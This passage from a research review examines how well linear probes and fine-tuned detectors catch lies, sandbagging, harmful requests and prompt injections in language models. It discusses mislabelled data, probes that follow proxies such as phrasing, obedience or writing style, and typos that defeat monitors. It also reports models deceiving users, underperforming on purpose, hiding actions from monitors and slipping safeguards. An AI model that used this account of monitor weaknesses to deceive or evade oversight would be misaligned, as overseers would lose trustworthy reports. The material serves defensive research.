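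Some of the extra disagreement probably comes from the judges' errors. They rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is grammatical, though literary. An SAE feature that seems to respond to bad grammar was also strongly active on this sentence. Language models may misclassify the same unusual sentences, so a probe and a panel of judges could agree and both be wrong.

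Measured against the judges' labels, the probes and the original CoLA labels were all about equally accurate. But on the sentences where the judges overruled CoLA's labels, the single SAE feature agreed with the judges most often, the 128-feature probe less often, and ordinary logistic regression considerably less often. A likely reason is that logistic regression had the most freedom to fit patterns in CoLA's labels, including the mistakes.

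Labels for lies were about as bad. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models, in 12 settings that tempt a model to lie. At first they used simple signals to label lies. For example, if a model changed its answer to match an opinion the user had hinted at, they counted this as sycophancy, or lying to please the user. But models also change their answers at random, so they counted every random change towards the hint as a lie.

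GPT-5 then relabelled the transcripts, using full information about each case. It changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% of those for self-sycophancy, where a model defends its own earlier answers against the evidence.

Hopkins and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with one human annotator's in seven categories, using ten examples in most of them. GPT-5 and the annotator agreed on all ten examples of sycophancy, but on only 70% of the cases where a model misreported its reasoning and 60% of the examples from games. With ten examples, an observed agreement of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The seven categories don't include self-sycophancy, where GPT-5 changed the most labels. Hopkins and colleagues write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

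### A detector trained on the corrected labels

Hopkins and colleagues used these labels to fine-tune models from Google's Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. Fine-tuning changes the models themselves, so the results may not carry over to linear probes.

Training on half of the lie types raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. The AUROC on the other half stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without training it. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

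Detectors carried over better between settings that looked similar. A detector trained on models that deny being able to draw pictures with text characters also worked on models that play chess badly on purpose, since both involve a claimed inability. Detectors for one kind of sycophancy worked fairly well on another. But training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and deliberate underperformance was nearly impossible to detect after training on other types.

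Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations:

- **The model may not know why it answered as it did.** In one setting, examples teach the model that a star marks the correct answer. The model then picks a wrong answer with a star, and justifies it without mentioning the star. The part of the process that writes the justification may have no information about the star's influence.
- **Some of the lies may be reflexes.** A model that is unsure of its answer may switch because the user's wording tipped the balance, without any attempt to mislead. The detector could then learn to recognise agreement.
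- **The situation may change what the model believes.** A model playing a press officer may contradict what it said elsewhere about a product recall because it holds different beliefs while playing the part. The detector could then learn to recognise the change of situation.

There is some evidence for the first possibility. Asking whether "the AI in this conversation" lied, which requires no self-knowledge, worked better than asking "Did you lie?" But a model that stays in character or doubles down when challenged would produce the same difference.

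All three would also mean that some of the corrected labels are still wrong. Hopkins and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model knows to be false. A model that doesn't know why it chose an answer, or that has come to believe what it says, is not lying by this definition.

The AUROC of 0.95 does not rule this out. Random errors would have pulled it towards 0.5, so the remaining errors must be either few or predictable from the transcript. Predictable errors would explain why the detector did well on familiar lie types and poorly on new ones. The same pattern could arise with correct labels if the detector learned a proxy for lying in each setting. Training the same detectors on the labels from before and after GPT-5's corrections, and comparing them on new lie types, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

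### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Two of these explanations come from Smith and colleagues, who argued in November 2025 that researchers lacked examples of strategic deception they could label with confidence.

Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that misleads its owner by whining at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may have learned that whining opens doors, or it may be trying to make the owner believe something. One could test this by checking whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is obviously sceptical. They describe a similar problem with a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The summaries alone can't show whether this is a plan to get past the monitor or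 just a habit that training rewarded.

To check for role-play, they asked several Google models whether they would expect to see the instructions from the honesty test MASK in real use. All except Gemma found most parts of MASK much less plausible than instructions from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The question itself may have made the models suspicious, so this doesn't prove that they treat MASK as fiction while answering it.

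In a more surprising experiment, on changed beliefs, Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model. It kept identifying itself as Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. When the instructions were to *pretend* to be Qwen, it returned to its usual identity after the same request. A researcher who labels "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini normally gives another answer may therefore be mislabelling a sincere statement. Smith and colleagues count something as a belief if it helps to predict behaviour, and by that standard they have a fairly strong case that Gemini's belief changed.

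MASK can also label a dishonest reply as honest. In one example, the model works for a church whose staff know about rats in the building. When asked about this, it admits that the staff are aware of "a minor pest issue", but invents the detail that the pests stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK counts the reply as honest because it checks only whether the model denies that the staff know. Smith and colleagues found low agreement between MASK's labels and those of a language model that judged the full transcripts, and when they read the transcripts themselves, they often agreed with the judge. But if the judge's labels replaced MASK's, the judge would score 100% by definition, and nobody could show that a probe was better.

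### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these difficulties, and think that each is useful but insufficient.

One alternative is to detect statements that the model believes to be false, which are much easier to produce than examples of strategic deception. The labels still depend on the model's beliefs, though, and a detector of such statements would miss a model that misleads people with true ones.

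Another option is to take the labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, the label is hard to dispute. This method misses any deception that the model does not write down, but Smith and colleagues thought that models at the time mostly needed to write out such plans.

Researchers can also train a belief into a model, for example with many invented documents that treat it as fact, and then have the model lie about it. This gives them more control over what the model believes, but they still have to check whether the belief took hold, and other work has found that it sometimes doesn't. Checking is harder if they also train the model to hide the belief.

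Studying models that act as agents looks more promising. If an agent edits a test file and then denies it, its action contradicts its words, whereas a chatbot only gives two conflicting statements, and it may be unclear which one it believes. But real tasks also allow more possible explanations for the behaviour, including misunderstood instructions.

The last option is to train the detector on simple cases and hope that it also works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but they object that nobody can test this without trustworthy examples, and a developer would need some evidence before halting a deployment because of an alarm.

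Another proposed test needs no label for each statement. In a game where lying helps, two equally good players should each win half the time. If giving one of them a lie detector raises its share of wins, the detector is providing useful information. The detector might only have learned who has a reason to lie in that game, so the proposal includes testing it on related games.

These arguments are weaker for other monitors. Whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack depends much less on what the model believes, and people can judge more of it by reading the request. A developer can also choose a narrower target for a deception monitor, such as replies that leave the user with a false belief about a purchase. The labels would then be easier to defend, as long as nobody calls the resulting direction "strategic deception".

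### Can a few good examples replace many doubtful ones?

If good examples of deception are scarce, a developer might check a handful very carefully and rely on those. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested how well several kinds of probe detect spam emails and dishonest replies from MASK when trained on only 1 to 10 positive (spam or dishonest) examples. They combined these with either an equal number of negative examples or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK).

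The table shows how much the extra negatives helped, averaged over the five best probes. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 1%. The last row shows the spam probes' results on text messages, which were not in their training data.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 points | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
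| MASK | +0.055 | +3.4 points | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −3.1 points | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Ordinary examples are easy to collect and partly make up for a lack of positive examples when the test data resemble the training data. On text messages, they mostly did not help, and recall fell.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but producing ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. Some of the generated emails were very similar, and the probes may have begun to learn the language model's style.

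They did not vary the quality of the labels, and their dishonest examples come from MASK, whose labels Smith and colleagues dispute. Whether a few checked positives can replace many doubtful ones depends on the kind of error. If a quarter of the doubtful positives are wrong at random and the negatives are plentiful and clean, ten checked positives are about as useful as 18 doubtful ones (10/0.75²), so a developer with 500 doubtful positives would do better to use them all. If the wrong quarter are innocent stories, the 500 will still tilt the probe's direction towards fiction, and the ten checked positives may well give a better probe.

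Ten examples are too few to measure that probe's recall precisely, though, and they are likely to resemble each other. If all ten come from chatbots playing salesmen, the probe may learn to detect sales talk.

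## Controlled tests of what a probe really responds to

If deception and sales talk always occur together in the data, a high test score can't show which of them a probe has learned to detect. Researchers can find out by changing one and keeping the other fixed. For example, a probe for harmful intent should stop firing when they remove the harm from a request but keep its phrasing, and should still fire when they change the phrasing but keep the harm.

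A probe may fail such a test because the activations it reads don't contain the concept, or because they do but the training data never separated it from a proxy. To check, a developer can fit a new probe to data in which the concept and the suspected proxy don't always occur together. If that probe passes on fresh examples, the activations contain the concept, and better data can fix the monitor. If it also fails, the developer learns less, because the information could still be in another layer, at another token, or in a form that a linear probe can't use.

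### Harmful requests with the harm taken out

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes for malicious requests on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Following earlier work, they took the activation for the last token of each request at the model's last layer. They trained a classifier on these activations from one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones. It was over 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same two sets.

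Next they trained probes on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on new sets. Two of these, HarmBench and AdvBench, contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them equals recall, which ranged from 0% to 43%. On Dolly, a harmless test set, the probes raised false alarms on 5% to 21% of requests.

The probe may have missed so many harmful requests because it learned only to separate questions from instructions. Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, so such a probe would do very well on this training data. It would then miss most of HarmBench and AdvBench, which tend to phrase harmful requests as instructions. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues did not break down their results by phrasing. They also report accuracy at a fixed threshold rather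 than AUROC, so the harmful requests may still have scored higher than the harmless ones, with all scores shifted downwards.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, was nearly as good on familiar data, with accuracy between 84% and 100% and mostly above 95%. This shows that vocabulary is enough to tell the datasets apart, but a probe could reach the same accuracy in another way.

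In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request but kept the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes, which had been trained on the original datasets, flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o reworded the rewrites to avoid the phrasing of the harmful requests, the false alarm rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

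| Test texts | Share flagged | Resulting errors |
|---|---:|---|
| Harmful requests from new sets | 0–43% | Misses on 57–100% |
| Harmless requests from a new set | 5–21% | False alarms |
| Harmless rewrites with the original phrasing | 63–92% | False alarms |
| The same rewrites, reworded | 0–17% | False alarms |
| Innocent questions with alarming words | 40–80% | False alarms |

Phrasing clearly has a large effect on these probes, but they also seem to respond to harmful content, since they flagged nearly all of the original harmful requests and somewhat fewer of the rewrites. Rewording the harmful originals as well would have shown how strongly the probes respond to that content without the familiar phrasing.

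### Does the model lack the concept?

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the requests in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, so they can identify harmful requests in the sets where the probes missed most of them. However, a model may compute the answer only when asked, so the activation for the last token of an ordinary request may not encode whether the request is harmful.

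The harmful requests and their harmless rewrites overlapped in a two-dimensional plot of the activations. But the plot shows only the two directions along which the activations vary most, so one of the thousands of directions it leaves out could still represent harm.

The failures did not depend on the choice of layer or classifier. Probes on the first, middle and last layers caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench. Logistic regression and a small neural network correctly classified only 23% to 30% of the harmless rewrites. Probes on models without assistant training did about as badly as the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their experiments don't support such a broad claim, because every probe read only the last token and was trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 texts from each. They never tried training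 data in which the superficial patterns didn't predict the label.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a controlled test of probes that detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. Kale and Vishwanath found that in the standard tests, position in the conversation and text length are enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. They then tested ordinary probes on the same conversations with the injection removed, and on harmless text formatted like an injection. Adding such cases to the training data as hard negatives, with nothing else changed, cut the false alarm rate from 41–80% to 4–27% on the conversations with the injection removed, and from 92–98% to 3–16% on the harmless text.

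These figures cover six models, in applications included in the probes' training data. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, up from 91%, so the improvement did not come from making the probes less sensitive overall. The activations therefore contained the information, but probes trained on the usual data had not isolated it. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks caught depended on the model and on how the threshold was set. The new training data also improved a text-only filter, so a developer could get some of the benefit without a probe.

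### Truth, or the answer the model is supposed to give

A probe's scores can also separate true from false almost perfectly but rank them in the wrong order. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The model's instructions give the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. A user then says he is an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It replies with a single letter, and the code linking letters to values changes every time, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

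| User | True value | Value the model should report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The probe's task is to predict the true value, so it should score trials with a true value of 1 higher than trials with a true value of 0. A probe fitted only to conversations with allies is trained on just the first two rows, where the last two columns are identical. The training labels, and therefore the resulting direction, are the same whether the developer calls it a "truth" probe or an "expected answer" probe.

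With rivals, the two columns are opposites. A score that follows the expected answer ranks every pair of rival trials in the wrong order for truth, so its AUROC for the truth is 0. For any score, the AUROC for the truth and the AUROC for the expected answer add up to 1 on these trials, because swapping the labels turns each correctly ordered pair into a wrongly ordered one.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game well until it lied to rivals every time. Across three training runs, the probe fitted to conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the model's final layer, so its AUROC for detecting the expected answer was 0.994. A second probe, fitted to conversations with both allies and rivals and labelled with the true value, reached 1.000 in all three runs.

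The truth was easy to read from the same activations, though someone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had learned to hide it. A monitor that raises an alarm when the probe's reading differs from the model's answer would miss the model's lies if the reading follows the expected answer, because the reading would match the lies. Reversing the probe's sign would not help, because the reversed probe would be wrong about conversations with allies.

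Fitting a probe only to truthful answers doesn't always reverse its ranking. In two other cases, reward training produced models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the flag. Probes fitted to these models' conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. The training labels are consistent with both readings, and neither the rate of lying nor the model's confidence in its answers predicted which one a probe would follow.

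Ordinary validation doesn't reveal it either. Jayabahu had Llama 3.1 8B play the game under 14 different wordings of the instructions. A single probe, fitted once on a further wording and then left unchanged, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials for all 14. Fitting a new probe for each wording gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the same trials, which on its own would look as though some wordings made the model hide the truth. For one wording, both the new probe and the fixed one classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

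The repair has limits. The probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. Fitting that probe also required labelled lies, which a developer may not have if the model has never been caught lying. And since the instructions state the value of the flag, the probe may just be detecting the model's stored copy of it.

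To test this last possibility, Jayabahu had Gemma work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. When the value was stated, a probe could read it by layer 4. When Gemma had to work it out, the probe was still at chance at layer 16 but scored 1.000 deeper in the model, so it was reading the result of a calculation and not just a copied word. In this version the model lied because it was instructed to, and attempts to use reward training to make a model lie selectively failed.

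### Published lie detectors and obedience

Jayabahu's game is artificial, but many published probes confuse truth with obedience in a similar way. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked a model questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They compared the activations on a correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", with those on a wrong answer in square brackets, "[11]". A truth probe should score the correct answer higher even though it breaks the formatting rule.

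They tested nine probes on Llama 3.3 70B, all taken or adapted from earlier work, including probes by Marks and Tegmark and by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Eight had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to score the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. The ninth scored 0.956, but it ranked true and false answers backwards in some of the other tests.

Many of these probes were trained on examples in which one instruction asked for honesty and another for lies, so the instruction alone can predict the label. To test the effect of this, von Klinski and colleagues had the model answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and in a role such as a flat-earther. They first tested the probes with each answer after its own instruction, then with both answers after the role-play instruction, so that only the answers differed. The AUROC of a probe applied to the model's response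 to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

They trained a new probe on simple true and false statements, plus questions that the model was instructed to answer wrongly. For those questions, the truthful answer was disobedient and also much less likely. The new probe scored 1.000 on the bracket test, which is unsurprising because its training data deliberately separated truth from obedience. Its score of 0.976 on the role-play answers under a shared instruction is better evidence, because its training data included no such roles.

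Again, the activations encoded the truth, but the old data had not isolated it. The list of proxies is probably incomplete, however. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the bracket test and two similar tests almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 on the role-play answers. A lying narrator in a story could also set off the new probe, because von Klinski and colleagues deliberately count a falsehood as a lie even when the user asked the model to play a role.

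### Pirates and Shakespeare

Probes are often trained on text in a single writing style and may stop working when the style changes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The training examples came from models instructed to answer either honestly or falsely. On held-out examples in the same neutral style, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

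Kumar then switched to eight other styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English and sarcasm. The average AUROC fell to 0.76 for the model with 4 billion parameters and to 0.49, no better than guessing, for the one with 27 billion. The problem was the narrow training data. When Kumar added four of the styles to it, the probes scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the four they had not seen, which shows that the larger model's activations were about as informative about deception as the smaller one's. The averages before and after cover different sets of styles, but that is unlikely to explain such large gains.

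It is less certain what the repaired probes detect. Every deceptive example, in every style, still included an instruction to answer falsely, so varying the style could not remove that proxy. According to Kumar's paper, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled "deceptive" in the main dataset may contain no deception, because the model sometimes gave the correct answer despite the instruction. Separating these examples from the real lies did not change the AUROC, as we would expect if the probes detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the model follows it.

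Kumar also rejects the idea that deception has a single direction. A probe restricted to the direction along which activations vary most had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more such directions recovered most of the signal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear classifier that uses five directions still projects activations onto a single direction. The result shows that the classifier's direction differs from the one with the most variation, which often reflects topic or phrasing. Poor transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence against a single general direction.

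### Typos

Small changes that don't alter a text's meaning can still affect a probe. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious requests, using about 168,000 texts from 29 datasets. The probe read Llama 3.1 8B's activation at the last token of the user's message. They then changed about three characters per message to introduce ordinary typing errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key in the last word or typing a full stop instead of a question mark.

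At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many malicious messages as before. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. Most of the lost recall came from malicious messages whose scores dropped into the range of the highest-scoring harmless ones.

The model itself mostly handled the typos correctly. When asked for the capital of "Crance", it interpreted the word as France and answered Paris. A language model compared its responses with and without the typos, and judged that the model had interpreted the request the same way in at least 98% of cases.

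The activations show why the probe was more sensitive. A typo rotates the activation at the mistyped token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A typo ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the final token's activation by only 4.7°. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4°, compared with the 34.6° that typically separates two unrelated messages. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore very sensitive to how the message ends.

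David and colleagues first retrained the probe on messages with typos, which raised recall on test messages with typos to 93.8%. They got better recall by adding a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and retraining the probe to read the activation at the end of that text. They then discarded the added text so that it didn't affect the model's reply. With this method, recall was 98.7% on messages with typos and 99.3% on messages without them.

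The model's activations contained the information the probe needed, but it was clearer a few tokens after the one the probe originally read. Training on more varied data recovered about 70% of the lost recall, and reading the later token recovered 95%. A small neural network reading the original last token lost as much recall as the linear probe, so a more powerful classifier would not have solved the problem.

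Probes that combined the scores of all tokens were also robust to errors near the end of a message, losing at most half a percentage point of recall. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, two probes that emphasise the most relevant tokens lost about 4 points, and one that averages over all tokens lost 17. That many typos also weakened the model's own safeguards, so the monitor is most likely to fail when it is needed. The model refused a request for help with breaking into the Pentagon, but when the same request was full of typos, it described the building's security measures.

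All the probe results come from one model, and the typing errors were a stress test, not a sample of real users' typing. Text from a new source reduced the probes' performance far more than the typos did. David and colleagues retrained the probes on 28 of the 29 datasets and tested them on the remaining one. On the seven datasets that contain both harmful and harmless messages, the average AUROC fell from about 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the original last-token probe caught only 39% of malicious messages. Reading after the added text raised this to 47%.

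All five types of probe raised false alarms on more than 97% of the examples in one set of harmless conversations that they hadn't been trained on, where an assistant uses software tools. When the training data included all 29 datasets, accuracy was above 99%. But a probe could reach that accuracy by learning to recognise each dataset, so we still can't tell whether the activations contain a general signal for harmful intent.

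## Tests of deception probes in situations they were not trained on

A developer can't collect examples of every way a model might deceive people, so a deception probe has to work on kinds of deception missing from its training data. Researchers test this by training a probe on one kind of deception and applying it to another. Their results range from nearly perfect to much worse than guessing, sometimes on the same model.

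### From simple examples to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using two simple datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of replies to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, including cases where the model conceals its insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

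"Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" reports a probe that distinguished honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The paper still describes this performance as "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

The 1% false-alarm rate measured on ordinary chat gives little indication of how many honest replies in a role-play or an insider-trading scenario would set off the alarm, and neither does a high AUROC.

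Suppose scores on ordinary chat follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Now suppose that role-play of any kind raises the average by 2, and deception raises it by another 3:

| Replies | Average score | Share flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary chat | 0 | 1% |
| Honest role-play | 2 | 37% |
| Deceptive role-play | 5 | 99.6% |

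The AUROC on role-play is 0.98 and recall is nearly perfect, yet the monitor flags more than a third of the honest role-play. A threshold of 4.33 would cut that share to 1% but lower recall to 75%.

A probe's measured recall can also depend heavily on how its threshold is computed. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute and found that the released code did not set the threshold as the original paper described. The code used the score that 1% of all tokens in the chat replies exceeded, instead of first averaging the scores within each reply. When they followed the paper's description, recall on role-play fell from 96% to 73.2%. Pooling tokens gives long replies more weight, so a few short replies with high averages probably had little influence on the original threshold.

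They also tested this kind of probe on models they had trained to hide something, such as what the model assumes about the user's gender. The median AUROC was 0.75, so the probes usually scored deceptive replies higher than honest ones. But with a threshold set on chat data, balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest replies not flagged) was only 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5, so most replies must have fallen on the same side of the threshold.

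### The wording of the instructions

In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined the first kind of training set more closely, using Gemma 2 9B. The two examples in each pair contain the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and differ only in the preceding instruction, which is to pretend to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. The probe does not use the last five tokens, so it can't rely on whether the statement is true.

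In one study, researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, against 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. The researchers concluded that these probes capture an intent to deceive rather than the content of the statements. A simpler reading is that the instructions define the example labels, so changing the instructions changes what the probe learns to separate. The small effect of the set of facts also doesn't show that training data in general matter little, since every set consisted of short factual statements.

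Next they wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. For each dataset, the table gives the AUROC of the probe from the standard instructions and of the best specific probe.

| Test set | Standard probe | Best specific probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
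| MASK, repeating a lie about known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Persuading a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Natarajan and colleagues found a likely reason in the transcripts for the reversed ranking on MASK's known facts. Several scenarios gave the model a role that called for lying, such as a company spokesperson. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer in a scenario about Boeing, and it may have responded to the conflict between the answer and the role, much like the probes that confused truth with obedience in von Klinski and colleagues' study. The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

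Some of these low scores could reflect labelling errors, because MASK's labels are disputed. But when probes were trained on part of each test set and tested on the rest, they scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so any widespread labelling errors in those nine must follow a pattern that probes can learn.

### Why the matched probes set an upper bound

The specific probes raised the average AUROC by 0.108 when Natarajan and colleagues ran all of them on each dataset and reported the best one. Choosing the best probe this way requires already having the correct labels.

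Part of the gain may be luck. One dataset has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies, so chance typically shifts a measured AUROC of about 0.7 by 0.07. If 16 probes were equally good and their errors were unrelated, the highest score would exceed their true AUROC by about 0.13 on average. The real probes made related errors and most datasets were larger, so the actual inflation is smaller but not zero.

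The larger problem is choosing a probe for a new reply. A developer who doesn't know whether the model is bluffing or concealing something can't tell which probe to trust. She could run all 16 and raise an alarm if any fires, but if each has a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate is 15%. Natarajan and colleagues found that many of the probes' scores were strongly correlated. This would lower the combined rate, but it would also mean the probes are less specialised than their names suggest.

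They made a fairer comparison with a single general probe, which they chose using 150 examples from three of the datasets and then tested on other examples. *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All*, the final version of the work, reports a gain of 0.032 for this probe. It also reports tests on synthetic data, which suggest that developers could achieve the larger gain if they knew the type of deception in advance. Knowing the type may be realistic for a company worried about one risk, such as a model that hides its abilities.

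Even the small general gain may not hold for other models. When Cooney and colleagues trained probes with these more varied instructions, the median accuracy across their models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.91 to 0.82 on a Gemma 4 model.

### Lies that score as honest

Kretschmar and colleagues built the benchmark Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on several kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes how its labels work. In the simplest setting, the user asks whether a statement is true, and the instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. In another setting, the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous when a user announces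 a harmful purpose.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* tested probes on four of these settings, using Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The training data included 1,000 examples from another collection of lies. The table shows the AUROC of a logistic regression probe at an early and a later layer, and of a probe trained on part of the test set.

| Lie | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the test set |
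|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims a false identity to persuade the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denies having dangerous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The probe in the last column read the activations after a follow-up question about deception, so its results aren't perfectly comparable with the others. They do show that a probe can use the model's activations to separate most of these lies from honest replies.

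The Mistral probes almost always scored false denials of dangerous knowledge as more honest than truthful answers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* cites a similar result from the original benchmark, an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B. These results suggest that deception in these settings is hard to separate from refusal and other safety behaviour. A false "I don't know how to do that" may resemble the careful answers that the training data labelled honest, while a truthful "yes" to a would-be attacker may resemble misbehaviour. To test this guess, researchers would have to vary honesty and caution separately.

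Bad labels explain some of the other results. Cooney and colleagues checked the labels on Llama 3.3 70B's replies in the setting where the model picks a wrong answer. The labels from their checking model differed from 34% of the original labels on lies and 13% of those on honest replies. If all these differences were due to random labelling errors, a perfect probe would have an AUROC of only about 0.77, which is close to the ceiling in the table. But random errors can't explain the AUROC of 0.31, because it is below 0.5.

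Probes on smaller models can also give honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones, as happened with the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging transcripts from the original Llama experiment. In five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on one of these three sets had an average AUROC of about 0.9 on new examples from that set, but 0.468 on the other two. Probes trained on role-play had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging. The role-play set contains free conversation and the sandbagging set contains multiple-choice answers. This difference alone can't explain the reversal, because the honest and deceptive sandbagging answers are both multiple-choice. The probes must also have responded to something that differs between them.

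### One direction or several

If a model represents all deception along one direction, a probe trained on any kind of deception could in principle find that direction, and failures would point to bad training data. But a developer needs training examples of every kind if each has its own direction.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these five types worked well on the others. But they did little better than chance on sycophantic lies (AUROC around 0.55), and they also failed when the instructions asked for dishonest statements. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

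That last result is weaker evidence for a general direction than it may seem. Suppose lies about facts raise only the first number in an activation, and sycophantic lies raise only the second. A probe trained on factual lies uses the direction (1, 0) and misses the sycophantic ones. A probe trained on both can use (1, 1) and catch both, even though the two kinds of lie have nothing in common. It would still miss a third kind that raises only a third number. Only a test on a kind of lie left out of the training data can show whether a probe has found a shared concept or just added separate directions together. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones, and warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

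They could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer from a measure of similarity between two probe directions:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

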